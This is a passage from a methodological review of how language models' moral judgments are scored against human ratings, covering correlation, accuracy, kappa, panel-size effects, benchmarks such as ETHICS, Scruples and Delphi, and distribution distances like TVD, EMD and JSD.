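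Range restriction would have lowered these within-group correlations even for a good model, because each group covers a narrow band of ratings. If the overall relationship were a single straight line with even scatter, a correlation of 0.99 would fall to about 0.74 among the wrong acts and 0.61 among the good ones. The observed 0.56 for the wrong acts is compatible with that, but the −0.09 for the good acts is not, since the top of its interval is only 0.42. GPT-4o-mini's ratings may well have partly tracked which wrongs people consider worse, but there is no sign that they tracked which good deeds people admire more.

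Noise in the human data is an unlikely explanation. The researchers split 374 participants between the original and the reworded items, so a little under 200 people rated each act, and each mean rating has a typical sampling error of about 0.1 points. The mean ratings of the good acts differ by about three times that much.

Nearly all the model's average ratings lie within a point of an end of the scale, which leaves little room for differences between acts at the same end. Its ratings are more extreme than people's by about 1.1 points for the wrong acts and 0.7 for the good ones. Ohio State University described the same tendency toward extreme ratings in Grizzard's study.

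The model's ratings for giving a coat to someone in the cold averaged 3.04 with an SD of 2.47, while most of the other SDs were below 0.3. Nine ratings of about 3.8 and one of −4 would produce these numbers, so the model probably reversed the scale in one of its ten ratings. Leaving this act out changes the correlation among good acts only from −0.09 to −0.06.

Disagreement within a group doesn't always reflect badly on the model. People rated executing a squad of surrendering enemy troops at −2.49 and taking a shortcut to win a marathon at −2.51. GPT-4o-mini rated them −4.00 and −3.80. Many readers would prefer the model's ratings, but a test of agreement with these raters counts the difference as an error.

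### The rewording test

Schröder and colleagues suspected that the models had reached the 0.99 correlation by recognising familiar wording rather than responding to its meaning. To test this, they changed a word or two in every scenario so that it described a different act. The beard example became cutting off an elder's beard "to shave him", and the campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners became a campaign to free rightfully convicted ones.

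People's average ratings moved by 2.20 points, while GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.42, GPT-3.5-turbo's by 0.75 and Llama-3.1-70B's by 1.18. Centaur is a version of that Llama model further trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments. Its ratings moved by 1.25, so the extra training made almost no difference. The models' correlations with people fell from 0.97–0.99 to 0.46–0.64, with GPT-3.5-turbo lowest and Llama highest.

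In the printed averages, the human rating crossed the midpoint for eight of the 30 acts, though only barely in one case, while GPT-4o-mini's rating stayed on its original side for all 30. The model rated shaving the elder at −3.82, and people rated it at +0.48. For the rightfully convicted prisoners, the model's average was +3.81 and the human average was −1.35.

Range restriction cannot account for most of the drop. The human means for the reworded acts are closer together, with an SD of 1.27, or 44% of the original figure. By the formula above, however, that would lower the correlation only from 0.99 to about 0.96.

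Dillion and colleagues argued in 2026 that some of Schröder's reworded items hardly make sense, such as "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten". If people don't know what a sentence describes, their average rating of it is a poor standard for a model. When participants rated how confusing each scenario was, the average was 2.70 for Schröder's reworded items, compared with 1.58 for Dillion's changed scenarios and about 1.45 for both sets of originals. People also disagreed more about Schröder's reworded items, with an average SD of 1.66 against 1.37 for Dillion's.

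They then looked at how much worse their four models did on Schröder's reworded items than on the originals.

| Adjustment | Increase in absolute error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 0.69 to 1.47 |
| For confusion | 0.63 | 0.06 to 1.20 |
| For confusion and disagreement | 0.44 | −0.21 to 1.08 |

After both adjustments, the gap is no longer statistically significant. On Dillion and colleagues' own changed scenarios, which participants found much clearer, the models' correlations were between 0.89 and 0.95. The researchers conclude that unstable human judgments probably explain much of the poor results on Schröder's items.

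This is a good reply to the claim that models respond only to familiar wording. The changed scenarios altered morally relevant facts, and a model that ignored the changes could hardly have followed people's ratings so closely. It answers Schröder's data less well. The adjusted gap is still 0.44 points, and its interval extends to 1.08, the size of the gap before adjustment. With only 30 pairs of scenarios, the analysis cannot show whether the adjustment removes all of the gap or none of it.

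It is also unclear what the adjustment removes. The rewording caused both the confusion and the disagreement, and people may disagree about an act because it is hard to judge rather than because the sentence is unclear. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that human variability reflects both noise in the standard and real moral disagreement, so their result doesn't rule out that the models do worse on harder items.

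Some of Schröder's sentences are also clear, such as those about shaving an elder or copying a classmate's notes about an exam. The researchers had also warned both participants and models that some of the behaviours would seem bizarre and that this was not an error. This warning made it less likely that people treated the odd words as typing mistakes, although it didn't explain what a tree would need rescuing from.

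The prisoners item is harder to classify. The sentence is coherent, but its ratings had an SD of 2.93, the largest of all 60. Perhaps some participants skimmed over "rightfully", as the model seems to have done, or perhaps participants disagree about such a campaign. An average rating can't show which explanation is correct.

Both tests have gaps. Schröder's items lower the correlation for a model that follows wording rather than meaning, but some of them have no settled human answer. Dillion's items have clearer human answers, and the high correlations on them show that these models follow many changes of meaning, but not whether a model would notice a single changed word that reverses a familiar scenario. A set of coherent one-word reversals, with the changed word (such as "rightfully") in bold if necessary, would test this better than either set of items.

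### Ranking acts of similar severity

One way to avoid inflating a correlation by mixing grave and trivial acts is to compare acts that are about equally serious. Wasson, Song and colleagues did this in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), using short descriptions of violations of seven moral principles, including physical care, fairness and loyalty. They sorted the descriptions into six bands of severity using earlier human ratings. Within each band, they asked GPT-5.2, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 4 which of two violations was worse, then asked again with the order reversed. The models answered without a reasoning stage, and the researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer.

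Six bands and two orders of presentation give 12 sets of choices per model, or 60 in all. In 36 sets, some ranking of the seven principles fitted the choices weakly, meaning that the model favoured the higher-ranked violation at least half the time on every pair. At a threshold of 90%, only eight sets fitted a ranking, and six of those were GPT-5.2's. Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the places where no ranking fitted, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and band. In one band, it moved physical care from the worst violation to the second least bad in Grok's ranking.

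Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, which produced a consistent ranking for four of the five models. All four put violations of physical care first and disloyalty last, as most people had done in an earlier study. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

Wasson and colleagues call the averaged order an artefact, which may be slightly too strong. Averaging over both orders of presentation cancels a preference for whichever option comes first, and it can reveal a weak tendency that single sets obscure. Physical care was one of the two worst violations in 28 of the 36 individual rankings, so the top of the averaged list has some basis. The middle positions are much less secure, and the averaged ranking is a poor guide to how a model will answer when asked about a particular pair.

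Researchers had long trusted ROUGE, a score that counts the words a machine's summary shares with a human-written one, because it ranked summarisation systems much as people did. New systems usually improve on old ones by small margins, so Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, estimated ROUGE's correlation with human judgments using only pairs of systems with similar scores. Their best estimate was close to zero.

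Range restriction guarantees some drop in such a test, so a low correlation on close pairs doesn't prove that a measure is worthless. But the drop matters if people need the measure for those pairs, as a psychologist does when choosing between two insults.

### Choosing items and reporting the result

The simplest remedy is to spread the scenarios over the whole scale. We would have learned more about GPT-4o-mini from Schröder's 30 scenarios if ten of them had human means between −2 and +2. The middle of the scale should include both acts that people agree are neutral and acts that divide them, because a model might handle only one kind well.

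When researchers deliberately choose varied items, r describes agreement on those items, not on the cases a model would meet in ordinary use. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and model ratings of 300 samples of chatbot behaviour, chosen in equal parts from the low, middle and high end of the model judges' ratings. The paper states that this wider range raises the agreement figures and that they apply only to the subset. Even with the wider range, correlations for single samples ran from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness.

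A paper can report the SD of the human means beside r so that readers can see whether two studies used comparable ranges. Thorndike's formula can then adjust both correlations to a common range, provided the ranges don't differ too much. In Schröder's data, adjusting to the full range changes the correlation for the wrong acts from 0.56 to 0.98 and the correlation for the good acts from −0.09 to −0.67, which is absurd for a model that separates good from bad perfectly. When the spreads differ sevenfold or ninefold, as they do here, the formula mostly magnifies noise.

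It also helps to report the correlation for a baseline that gives every wrong act one score and every good act another. If that baseline gets 0.99 on the same items, a model's 0.99 shows only that it can separate right from wrong. Separate correlations within the wrong acts and within the good acts then show whether the model also matches human judgments of how wrong or how good each act is, as long as each group contains enough items and enough variety.

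Results should also be split by how much people agree. Russo and colleagues found that models matched the Reddit verdicts on dilemmas with high consensus but failed to capture the spread of opinion on those with low consensus. Dickerson and colleagues found a similar divide in their kidney study. When one patient was better on every attribute, typically more than 90% of people chose that patient, and so did the models. When the attributes conflicted, most models in several scenarios preferred the patient most people did not choose. A single score for either study would depend on how many easy cases were included.

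Consensus does not always make a case easy for a model, though. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared the advice of language models with the top-voted human comments on posts about troubled relationships. The gap between human and model advice was 0.17 among posts where at least half of the comments favoured leaving the partner, 0.30 where at least 70% did, and 0.34 at thresholds of 80% and 90%. Part of the increase comes from the selection of posts, since stricter thresholds pick those where the human advice is more one-sided, which widens the gap for a model that always hesitates. Still, these were cases such as clear abuse, where agreement among people should have made the answer easier to find. A study that assumed models do well on high-consensus items would have missed the problem.

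Finally, the items in any study are a sample of the scenarios that could have been written, and the uncertainty in r should reflect that. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) describes a method that is easy to apply here. From 30 items, a researcher draws 30 at random, putting each back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher calculates r for this new set, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Drawing the raters at random in the same way adds the uncertainty from the choice of raters.

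None of Schröder's 30 scenarios fall in the middle of the scale, so every resample will have the same gap, and nearly every one will give an r of about 0.99. The narrow interval is correct for scenarios of that kind, but it doesn't show how the model would do on acts between the extremes.

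## Matching the majority verdict

In studies that use majority labels, a model's accuracy is the share of items on which it gives the same verdict as most people. In the six-scenario example, Model A's accuracy is 100%, Model B's is 67% and Model C's is 50%, the reverse of their order by correlation. Model A scores 100% because it always matches the majority, even though its answers don't reflect the four people in ten who reject the act in scenario 3. Model C calls all six acts acceptable, so it matches the majority only on the three acts that most people approve.

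### From answers to labels

To calculate accuracy, a researcher reduces the human answers on each item to one label, does the same with the model's output, and counts the matches. How the researcher chooses these labels can change the score by tens of points.

Researchers need a cut-off to turn ratings on a scale into a majority verdict. The cashier who pockets a dropped coin got three ratings of −1 and two of 0, so the majority label is "wrong" if every rating below zero counts as "wrong". If only ratings of −2 and below count as "wrong", the label is unanimously "acceptable". If negative ratings count as "wrong" and 0 becomes a third label, "neutral", the majority label is again "wrong", and a model that answers "neutral" gets no credit for agreeing with two of the five raters.

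Panels with an even number of raters can also tie. If the population divides 60–40 on an act, a random panel of ten will split five to five about 20% of the time. The researcher can drop tied items, assign each one a verdict at random or give them all the same verdict. Dropping them usually raises the score, because tied items tend to be the ones that models get wrong.

Researchers face similar choices with the model's answers. For scenario 3, 45% of Model B's answers are "acceptable", so its majority label is "not acceptable", but a researcher who asked only once would get "acceptable" nearly half the time. The table shows the three models' accuracy under four ways of handling the same data.

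| Method | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's more frequent answer, all six scenarios | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| One answer per scenario (average result) | 100% | 72% | 63% |
| "Acceptable" only if at least 80% of the model's answers approve | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| The model's more frequent answer, without contested scenarios 3 and 4 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The stricter cut-off doubles Model C's accuracy. Model C ranks the scenarios as people do, so some cut-off must separate the acts that most people approve of from the rest. Correcting a lenient model this way is reasonable if the researcher sets the cut-off using other items, but choosing it after looking at these six labels would guarantee a misleadingly high accuracy.

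Researchers also have to decide how to score refusals. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions and matches the majority on 72. Its accuracy is 90% if the researcher drops the refusals and 72% if they count as misses. Some teams try to prevent refusals through the prompt. Russo and colleagues told their models to answer ACCEPTABLE or UNACCEPTABLE and then give a rationale, with no option to answer "it depends".

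### Agreement beyond chance

If most people consider 90 of 100 acts wrong, a program that always answers "wrong" is 90% accurate. This baseline can vary even within one data set. In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) labelled German passages by whether they used moral values to support a demand, which is a judgment about language rather than about right and wrong. Such passages made up 18% of the training set and 45% of the test set, mainly because the team had checked the test set more thoroughly. Always answering "no" would therefore score 82% on the training set and 55% on the test set.

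Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two judges would match if they applied labels at random but used each label as often as the real judges do. For each label, the researcher multiplies the two judges' frequencies, then adds the products. People and Model B both use each label for half of the six scenarios, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.67 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.33. Model A's kappa is 1. Model C uses only one label, so its chance agreement and actual match rate are both 0.5, and its kappa is 0. The program that always prints "wrong" also gets 0, because its chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, the same as its actual match rate.

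F1 scores one label at a time. For the label "wrong", precision is the share of the model's "wrong" verdicts that match the majority, and recall is the share of the majority's "wrong" verdicts that the model also gives. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The program that always prints "wrong" has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.95 for "wrong" but 0 for "acceptable". Its macro-F1, the plain average of F1 over the labels, is 0.47. A paper that reports a single F1 should therefore specify which label it refers to.

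Kappa has its own weakness, because it can fall when one label dominates even if accuracy doesn't change. A model that correctly labels 90% of the wrong acts and 90% of the acceptable acts has a kappa of 0.80 on a set with equal numbers of each. Its kappa falls to 0.59 if 90% of the acts are wrong and to 0.24 if 98% are wrong, though its accuracy is 90% in all three cases.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case in which two raters agreed 98% of the time but had a kappa of 0.00. They checked 100 edited scenarios to see whether each edit had changed the intended feature. One rater answered yes every time and the other 98 times, so chance agreement was also 98%. When the raters checked whether the edits had caused unintended changes, they agreed 75% of the time, with a kappa of −0.04. This low kappa reflected real disagreement, since one rater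 found such changes in 19 scenarios and the other in eight, with little overlap.

For two labels, prevalence-adjusted kappa sets chance agreement at 0.5 whatever the label frequencies are, so it equals 2 × agreement − 1. It gives the first question a sensible 0.96, but it also gives 0.50 to the raters who agreed slightly less than chance and 0.80 to the program that always prints "wrong". It can't solve the base-rate problem because it is accuracy on a different scale. The clearest remedy is to report the match rate separately for acts that most people call wrong and acts that most people accept. The program that always prints "wrong" then gets 100% and 0%, and the 90% model gets 90% on both, however many of each kind the test contains.

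Kappa also depends on the number of labels. The same study used GPT-4.1-mini to sort verdicts into categories. The kappa between this classifier and human readers was 0.35 to 0.45 with five categories and 0.79 to 0.90 with two. Two human annotators had a kappa of 0.588 with each other. Kappas from two-label and five-label studies are therefore not comparable. A classifier that reads a model's free-text answers also adds its own errors to the model's score.

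### Small panels and divided items

The majority label comes from a sample of raters, whose majority view may differ from the population's. If 60% of a population considers an act wrong, a random panel of five will have a majority for "wrong" only 68% of the time. The other 32% of the time, the label will be the opposite of what most people think.

| Population split | 3 raters | 5 raters | 25 raters |
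|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 57% | 59% | 69% |
| 60–40 | 65% | 68% | 85% |
| 70–30 | 78% | 84% | 98% |
| 80–20 | 90% | 94% | over 99% |
| 90–10 | 97% | 99% | over 99% |

Noisy labels lower the scores of good models and shrink the differences between models. If the population splits 60–40 on every item and the majority of five raters sets each label, a model that always matched the population's majority would score 68% on average. A model that matched it on 80% of items would score 61%. The real difference of 20 points would shrink to seven, which a study with 100 items could easily miss.

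Even with perfect labels, accuracy gives an item on which people divide 55–45 the same weight as one on which they divide 99–1. For example, two models could each match the majority on 90 of 100 items, half of them 55–45 and half 99–1. Suppose the first model's ten misses are all on 99–1 items, where almost nobody agrees with it, and the second's are all on 55–45 items, where 45% of people do. The models have the same accuracy, but the average share of people who agree with a model's verdict on an item is 67% for the first and 76% for the second, out of a possible 77%. This average takes little extra work to calculate.

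Splitting accuracy by level of consensus is even more informative. In the six-scenario example, Model B matches the majority on all four easy items and misses only the two contested ones, which are close calls. Model C scores 50% on each group, and its misses on the easy items include approving of two acts that nearly everyone rejects.

Scenarios should be split by how much people agree, not by how much models agree. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) sorted 100 scenarios by whether five models gave the same verdict without a reasoning stage, which left 79 agreed and 21 disputed. With reasoning on, the average number of model pairs that agreed on a disputed scenario rose to 6.7 out of 10, while about 5% of the other scenarios became disputed. Some of this change would probably have occurred in any second round, because some scenarios landed in each group by chance.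 The same problem arises when a small human panel supplies both the majority label and the measure of consensus. A population that divides 80–20 can easily produce a unanimous panel of five, so it is better to measure consensus with a separate group of raters.

Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a model wavers on the items that divide people. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found the highest verdict agreement, 0.65, for GPT-4o-mini. It also measured the share of each judge's responses that fell near the line between two verdicts. This share was 0.6 for people but at most 0.2 for the GPT and Claude 4.5 models. Claude 3 Haiku was much closer to people, at 0.5, although its verdict agreement was only 0.45. Some small open models were also indecisive, but their agreement was so low (0.30 to 0.35) that the study attributes their wavering to random noise.

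### ETHICS, Scruples and Delphi

Early benchmarks dealt with disagreement in different ways, and Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) filtered it out in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Crowd workers wrote most of the more than 130,000 examples in the ETHICS benchmark, and other workers relabelled them. For the commonsense, justice and deontology tasks, the team kept an example only if at least four of five relabellers agreed. The longer commonsense scenarios came from the same kind of Reddit forum that Russo's team later used, and each needed at least 100 votes with 95% on one side. The team balanced the two labels in these scenarios, so always giving the same answer would score about 50%.

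The four-of-five rule does not reliably exclude items that divide people. An item on which people split 60–40 passes 42% of the time, and about a fifth of those that pass are labeled with the minority's verdict. This probably did little damage to ETHICS, because the team avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. The rule would let many divided items through if it were applied to real dilemmas.

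Some ETHICS scores are also lower than ordinary accuracy would be, because a model earned credit only if it got a whole group of related examples right. In the justice task, random guessing scored 6.3%, the chance of four correct guesses in a row. The best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, scored 59.9%, which would correspond to about 88% on single examples if its errors were independent. The commonsense task used plain accuracy. After training on ETHICS data, RoBERTa-large scored 90.4% on the regular test set, but only 63.4% on a harder set of examples that two smaller models had found difficult. GPT-3, which saw only a few examples in its prompt, scored 73.3% on the regular set and 66.0% on the harder one.

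Hendrycks and colleagues also had ten English-speaking workers in India judge each short commonsense example. The majority verdict, with ties broken at random, matched the American label 93.9% of the time. The team suspected that misunderstood idioms caused many of the mismatches. They also collected about 1,000 Reddit scenarios on which voters had split roughly evenly, and tested whether they could use a model's uncertainty to distinguish these from clear cases. With the best model, this worked for 69% of pairs containing one divided and one clear scenario, compared with 50% for guessing.

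For *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) collected 32,766 Reddit anecdotes with 626,714 judgments about who was in the wrong: the author, the other person, everybody, nobody, or "more information needed". They labeled each anecdote with the option that got the most votes, and preserved the disagreement by publishing the vote counts. The median anecdote had eight votes, so many of these labels were unreliable.

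Most of the labels were that the other person was in the wrong. A baseline that always gave this answer had a macro-F1 of 0.161 on the test set, which implies an accuracy of about 67%. Accuracy alone could therefore have made the baseline look respectable. The best trained model scored a macro-F1 of 0.305, and humans scored 0.490. Lourie and colleagues estimated that even a predictor given the exact split of opinion on every anecdote would score only 0.707, because chance partly determines which option gets the most votes in a small sample. They recommended accuracy or F1 for clear-cut tasks and distances between distributions for ambiguous ones.

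In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) returned to counting matches, on a much larger scale. They trained a model called Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowd judgments that includes the commonsense part of ETHICS. On examples held back from training, Delphi matched the crowd's label 92.8% of the time, and GPT-3 did so 60.2% of the time. The paper presented these results as evidence that language models lacked a moral sense and needed explicit teaching.

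Later figures from the same project suggest that labelling conventions partly explain Delphi's lead over GPT-3. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3 rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some labelled examples, and that Delphi reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of its training data. Neither could have learned much about morality from so few examples. They more likely learned how this data set uses its labels, such as where "neutral" ends and "positive" begins. GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples, so its gap to Delphi may also be partly due to labelling conventions.

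The 92.8% accuracy score also doesn't show which judgments Delphi got wrong, because it counts every error equally, whether the subject is human rights or table manners. Jiang and colleagues separately tested Delphi on about 8,000 statements that a particular group of people has a particular human right. Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements overall, but 6.1% of those about groups defined by socioeconomic status, such as poor or homeless people.

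Recent work on items that people disagree about has mostly followed the advice from Scruples, and teams such as Russo's compare shares of votes instead of labels. Majority labels remain common for clear-cut cases, and ETHICS is still used as a source of items.

### The same verdict on different grounds

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* took its 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of the five domains. Machidon and colleagues considered many of the original items too shallow for their purpose, since a reader could settle them with common knowledge or from a single loaded word. They kept short items that seemed to require moral judgment and collected new labels. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2, two sizes of Google's open model Gemma, and two sizes of GaMS, a Slovene-centred family based on Gemma.

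Annotators and models answered a different question in each domain: whether an act was morally wrong (commonsense), whether an excuse for not doing a duty was reasonable (deontology), whether someone's expectation was reasonable (justice), which of two options was better (utilitarianism), and whether a character showed a certain trait (virtue). The table gives the share of items on which each model matched the annotators' majority.

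| Model | Overall | Commonsense | Deontology | Justice | Utilitarianism | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.9% | 91.0% | 93.9% | 82.0% | 91.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7% | 94.0% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 87.9% | 85.0% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 88.3% | 93.0% | 87.8% | 85.0% | 91.9% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 27B | 85.9% | 92.0% | 88.8% | 73.0% | 87.9% | 88.0% |
| GaMS 27B | 80.0% | 88.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 78.8% | 86.9% |
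| GaMS 12B | 79.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 76.0% | 77.8% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 12B | 78.5% | 91.0% | 81.6% | 81.0% | 50.5% | 88.0% |

Judging from the percentages, 497 items had a usable majority label, and the top three models matched 442, 441 and 439 of them. These totals are too close to rank the three models, but the domain scores differ more. Gemma 12B did well on virtue and commonsense morality but no better than chance on utilitarianism. Claude and Gemma 27B did worst on justice.

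The study gives kappa only for all the domains together, with values from 0.849 to 0.857 for the top three models. Comparing these with the annotators' own kappa of 0.755 is misleading, because kappa can't exceed about 0.78 with two labels and 88.9% agreement. The reported values imply a chance agreement of about 0.22, which would make sense if the calculation had pooled the labels of all five tasks. Pooling would count "option A" as a possible answer to whether an act was wrong, and so underestimate chance agreement. If chance agreement were instead about 0.51, as the annotators' figure implies, Claude's kappa would be about 0.77, roughly the same as the annotators' own.

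Pairs of annotators agreed on 88.1% of the labels. With three annotators per item, that means all three agreed on about 82% of the items and split two to one on the rest, or roughly 90 items. Claude disagreed with the majority on 55 items. The published scores don't show whether these were mostly split items, where Claude would be siding with one of the three annotators, or unanimous items, where it would be contradicting all three. The annotators shared a broadly Central European background, so a two-to-one majority among them is weak evidence of what people elsewhere would say.

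The study mainly examines the reasons behind matching labels. One deontology item pairs the question "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" with the excuse "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and all the models rejected the excuse, but two annotators classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across the domain, the annotators' most common classification was "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the models' was "morally wrong" (57.0% for the three leading models and 55.8% for the open ones). When annotators named the principle at stake in these items, they chose promise-keeping most often (26.9%). The models chose it far less often and put more weight on harm, respect and justice.

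This evidence is stronger than the overlap figures for single items. Machidon and colleagues call the deontology principles the strongest divergence because people and models overlapped least there, at 0.235. But two annotators overlapped by only 0.265 on the same question, so the models were nearly as close to people as people were to one another. The gap was larger for classifying excuses, where a person and a model agreed 53.7% of the time and two people agreed 63.2% of the time. The reasons are also only those the models stated, which may not be what produced their verdicts.

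Even so, models that score almost the same on labels can differ in their stated reasons. Claude and Gemini differed by a single matching label, but Claude's mix of reasons was close to the annotators' and Gemini's was much further away.

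## Distances between response distributions

Model A in the six-scenario example has perfect accuracy even though it never gives a minority verdict. A distance between response distributions counts this omission as an error, because it compares the share of people who chose each answer with the share of the model's responses that gave that answer.

With only two possible verdicts, the gap between two response distributions is the difference in their shares of "acceptable" answers. In scenario 3, 60% of people's answers and 100% of Model A's are "acceptable", so the gap is 0.4. Over the six scenarios, the average gap is 0.17 for Model A, 0.12 for Model B and 0.30 for Model C. The models rank in the same order by mean squared error, with Model B best and Model C worst.

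### Distances for more than two answers

Total variation distance (TVD) extends the subtraction to any number of answers:

TVD = ½ × the sum of |human share − model share| over all possible answers

Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's and people's shares for each verdict. Halving the sum prevents double counting, since an answer missing from one verdict is surplus in another. TVD is the smallest share of its answers that a model would have to change to match the human distribution exactly. It runs from 0 to 1, and with two verdicts it equals the absolute difference between the model's and people's shares for either verdict.

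The formula works only if the model's shares add up to 1. Some researchers use the probability that a model assigns to each listed answer, but the model may put nearly all its probability on other words. The shares are then all close to zero, and TVD is about 0.5 even though the model would almost never give a listed answer. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports this problem for a model without extra training. When the study instead grouped 100 generated answers and rescaled their shares to add up to 1, the same model had a TVD of 1 on about 30% of the questions.

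TVD also ignores how far apart two answers are. If everyone rates an act +2, a model that always answers +1 and a model that always answers −4 both have a TVD of 1, although the first is off by one point and the second gives a strongly negative rating to an act that everyone approves of. Earth mover's distance (EMD), also known as Wasserstein distance, multiplies each misplaced share of answers by the number of scale points it must move to make the two distributions match, then adds up the products, using the set of moves that gives the smallest total.

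On an evenly spaced scale, EMD is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' cumulative shares at each point. A cumulative share is the share of answers at or below that point. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) uses this formula on a seven-point moral scale to measure how far a cue in the prompt shifts a model's answers, so its distances run from 0 to 6.

The table compares four models on an act that everyone rates +2. Its last column is Jensen-Shannon distance (JSD), which the next part explains.

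| Model's answers | TVD | EMD | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All +1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All −4 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| Half +2, half −4 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.56 |
| 90% +2, 10% +1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The model that splits its answers between +2 and −4 scores better on TVD than the model that always answers +1, but its EMD is three times as large. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to reward exact matches, as TVD does, or closeness, as EMD does.

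EMD is never smaller than the difference between the two means, and it can be much larger. The scenarios of the cashier who pockets a coin and the woman who reports her brother both had a mean rating of −0.6, but the EMD between their distributions is 2.4 points. Dividing EMD by TVD gives the average distance a misplaced answer must be moved, which helps to show whether a model's errors are only slightly off.

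EMD treats all steps on the scale as equal, so it gives no extra weight to a move across the midpoint, from condemnation to approval.

Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, used a simpler measure that also counts steps. They gave 11 models 400 social and moral rules of thumb, each of which 50 people had already judged on a five-point scale. The score is the number of steps between the model's answer and the most common human answer. Larger misses therefore count for more, but the score ignores how the human answers were distributed. A model that gives the most common answer gets a perfect score whether 20 of the 50 people chose it or all of them did, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

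### Answers that a model never gives

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of the difference between distributions in machine learning, but it is a poor fit for this task. It divides the human share of each answer by the model's share, takes the logarithm, and averages the results using the human shares as weights:

KL = the sum of human share × log₂(human share / model share)

If some people give an answer that the model never gives, the formula divides by zero and the KL divergence is infinite. In scenario 2, 90% of people answer "acceptable", and Model A always does. The gap is only 0.1, but the divergence is infinite, and so is Model A's average over all six scenarios. If the two distributions are swapped, so that the model's shares are the weights, the divergence is 0.15.

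A common fix is to replace the zero with a small number, but the result then depends heavily on which number is chosen. The divergence is 0.21 if Model A's share of "not acceptable" is set to 1%, and 0.86 if it is set to 0.01%. Cross-entropy has the same weakness because it equals KL divergence plus a term that depends only on the human answers. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* reports cross-entropy along with the average absolute gap. Using the model's probabilities instead of counting its answers makes exact zeros less likely.

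JSD avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, which is above zero wherever either distribution is. It is the square root of the mean of the two distributions' KL divergences from that average. JSD is the same in both directions and, with base-2 logarithms, runs from 0 to 1.

JSD still penalises a model for leaving out a minority view. Model A's gap of 0.10 in scenario 2, where it omits the one person in ten who objects, gives a JSD of 0.23. Model B's larger gap of 0.15 in scenario 3, where both verdicts are common, gives only 0.13. The average JSD over the six scenarios is 0.24 for Model A, 0.16 for Model B and 0.29 for Model C. The models rank in the same order as they do by average gap, but Model A is now much closer to Model C. Like TVD, JSD does not depend on how the answers are ordered.

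### How large a distance should be expected

Two samples from the same population rarely have identical shares, so even a perfect model has a distance above zero. Suppose half of a population approves of an act, and a model approves of it with probability one half. If a researcher asks ten people and collects ten answers from the model, the two shares will differ by 0.18 on average. The table shows this sampling floor for other sample sizes and for an act that 90% of people approve of.

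| People | Model answers | Population split 50–50 | Population split 90–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 10 | Thousands | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 32 | 32 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

When there are two possible verdicts and people and the model approve at the same underlying rate p, sampling error alone produces an average total variation distance of roughly 0.8 × √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n + 1/m)), where n is the number of people and m is the number of model answers.

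Small samples can hide the advantage of a model that varies its answers correctly. On the 90–10 act, a model that always approves has an expected gap of 0.10. A model that reproduces the population exactly has the same expected gap when ten people are compared with ten model answers. Collecting thousands of answers from each model, still with ten people, would lower the matching model's expected gap to 0.07 and leave the always-approving model's at 0.10.

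The noise floor tends to be higher when there are more possible answers. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) drew 30 answers at random from the true distribution for each of their survey questions. The average TVD between the sample and the true distribution was 0.115. Subtracting this floor from a model's score would overcorrect, because noise adds very little to a distance that is already large. It is better to report both the score and the floor.

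A distance also needs a comparison at the other end, such as the score of a guess that gives every answer an equal share. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, built this into their score for 45 models on 20 data sets, most of them about opinions, personality or decisions rather than morals:

score = 100 × (1 − model's TVD / average TVD of the even guess)

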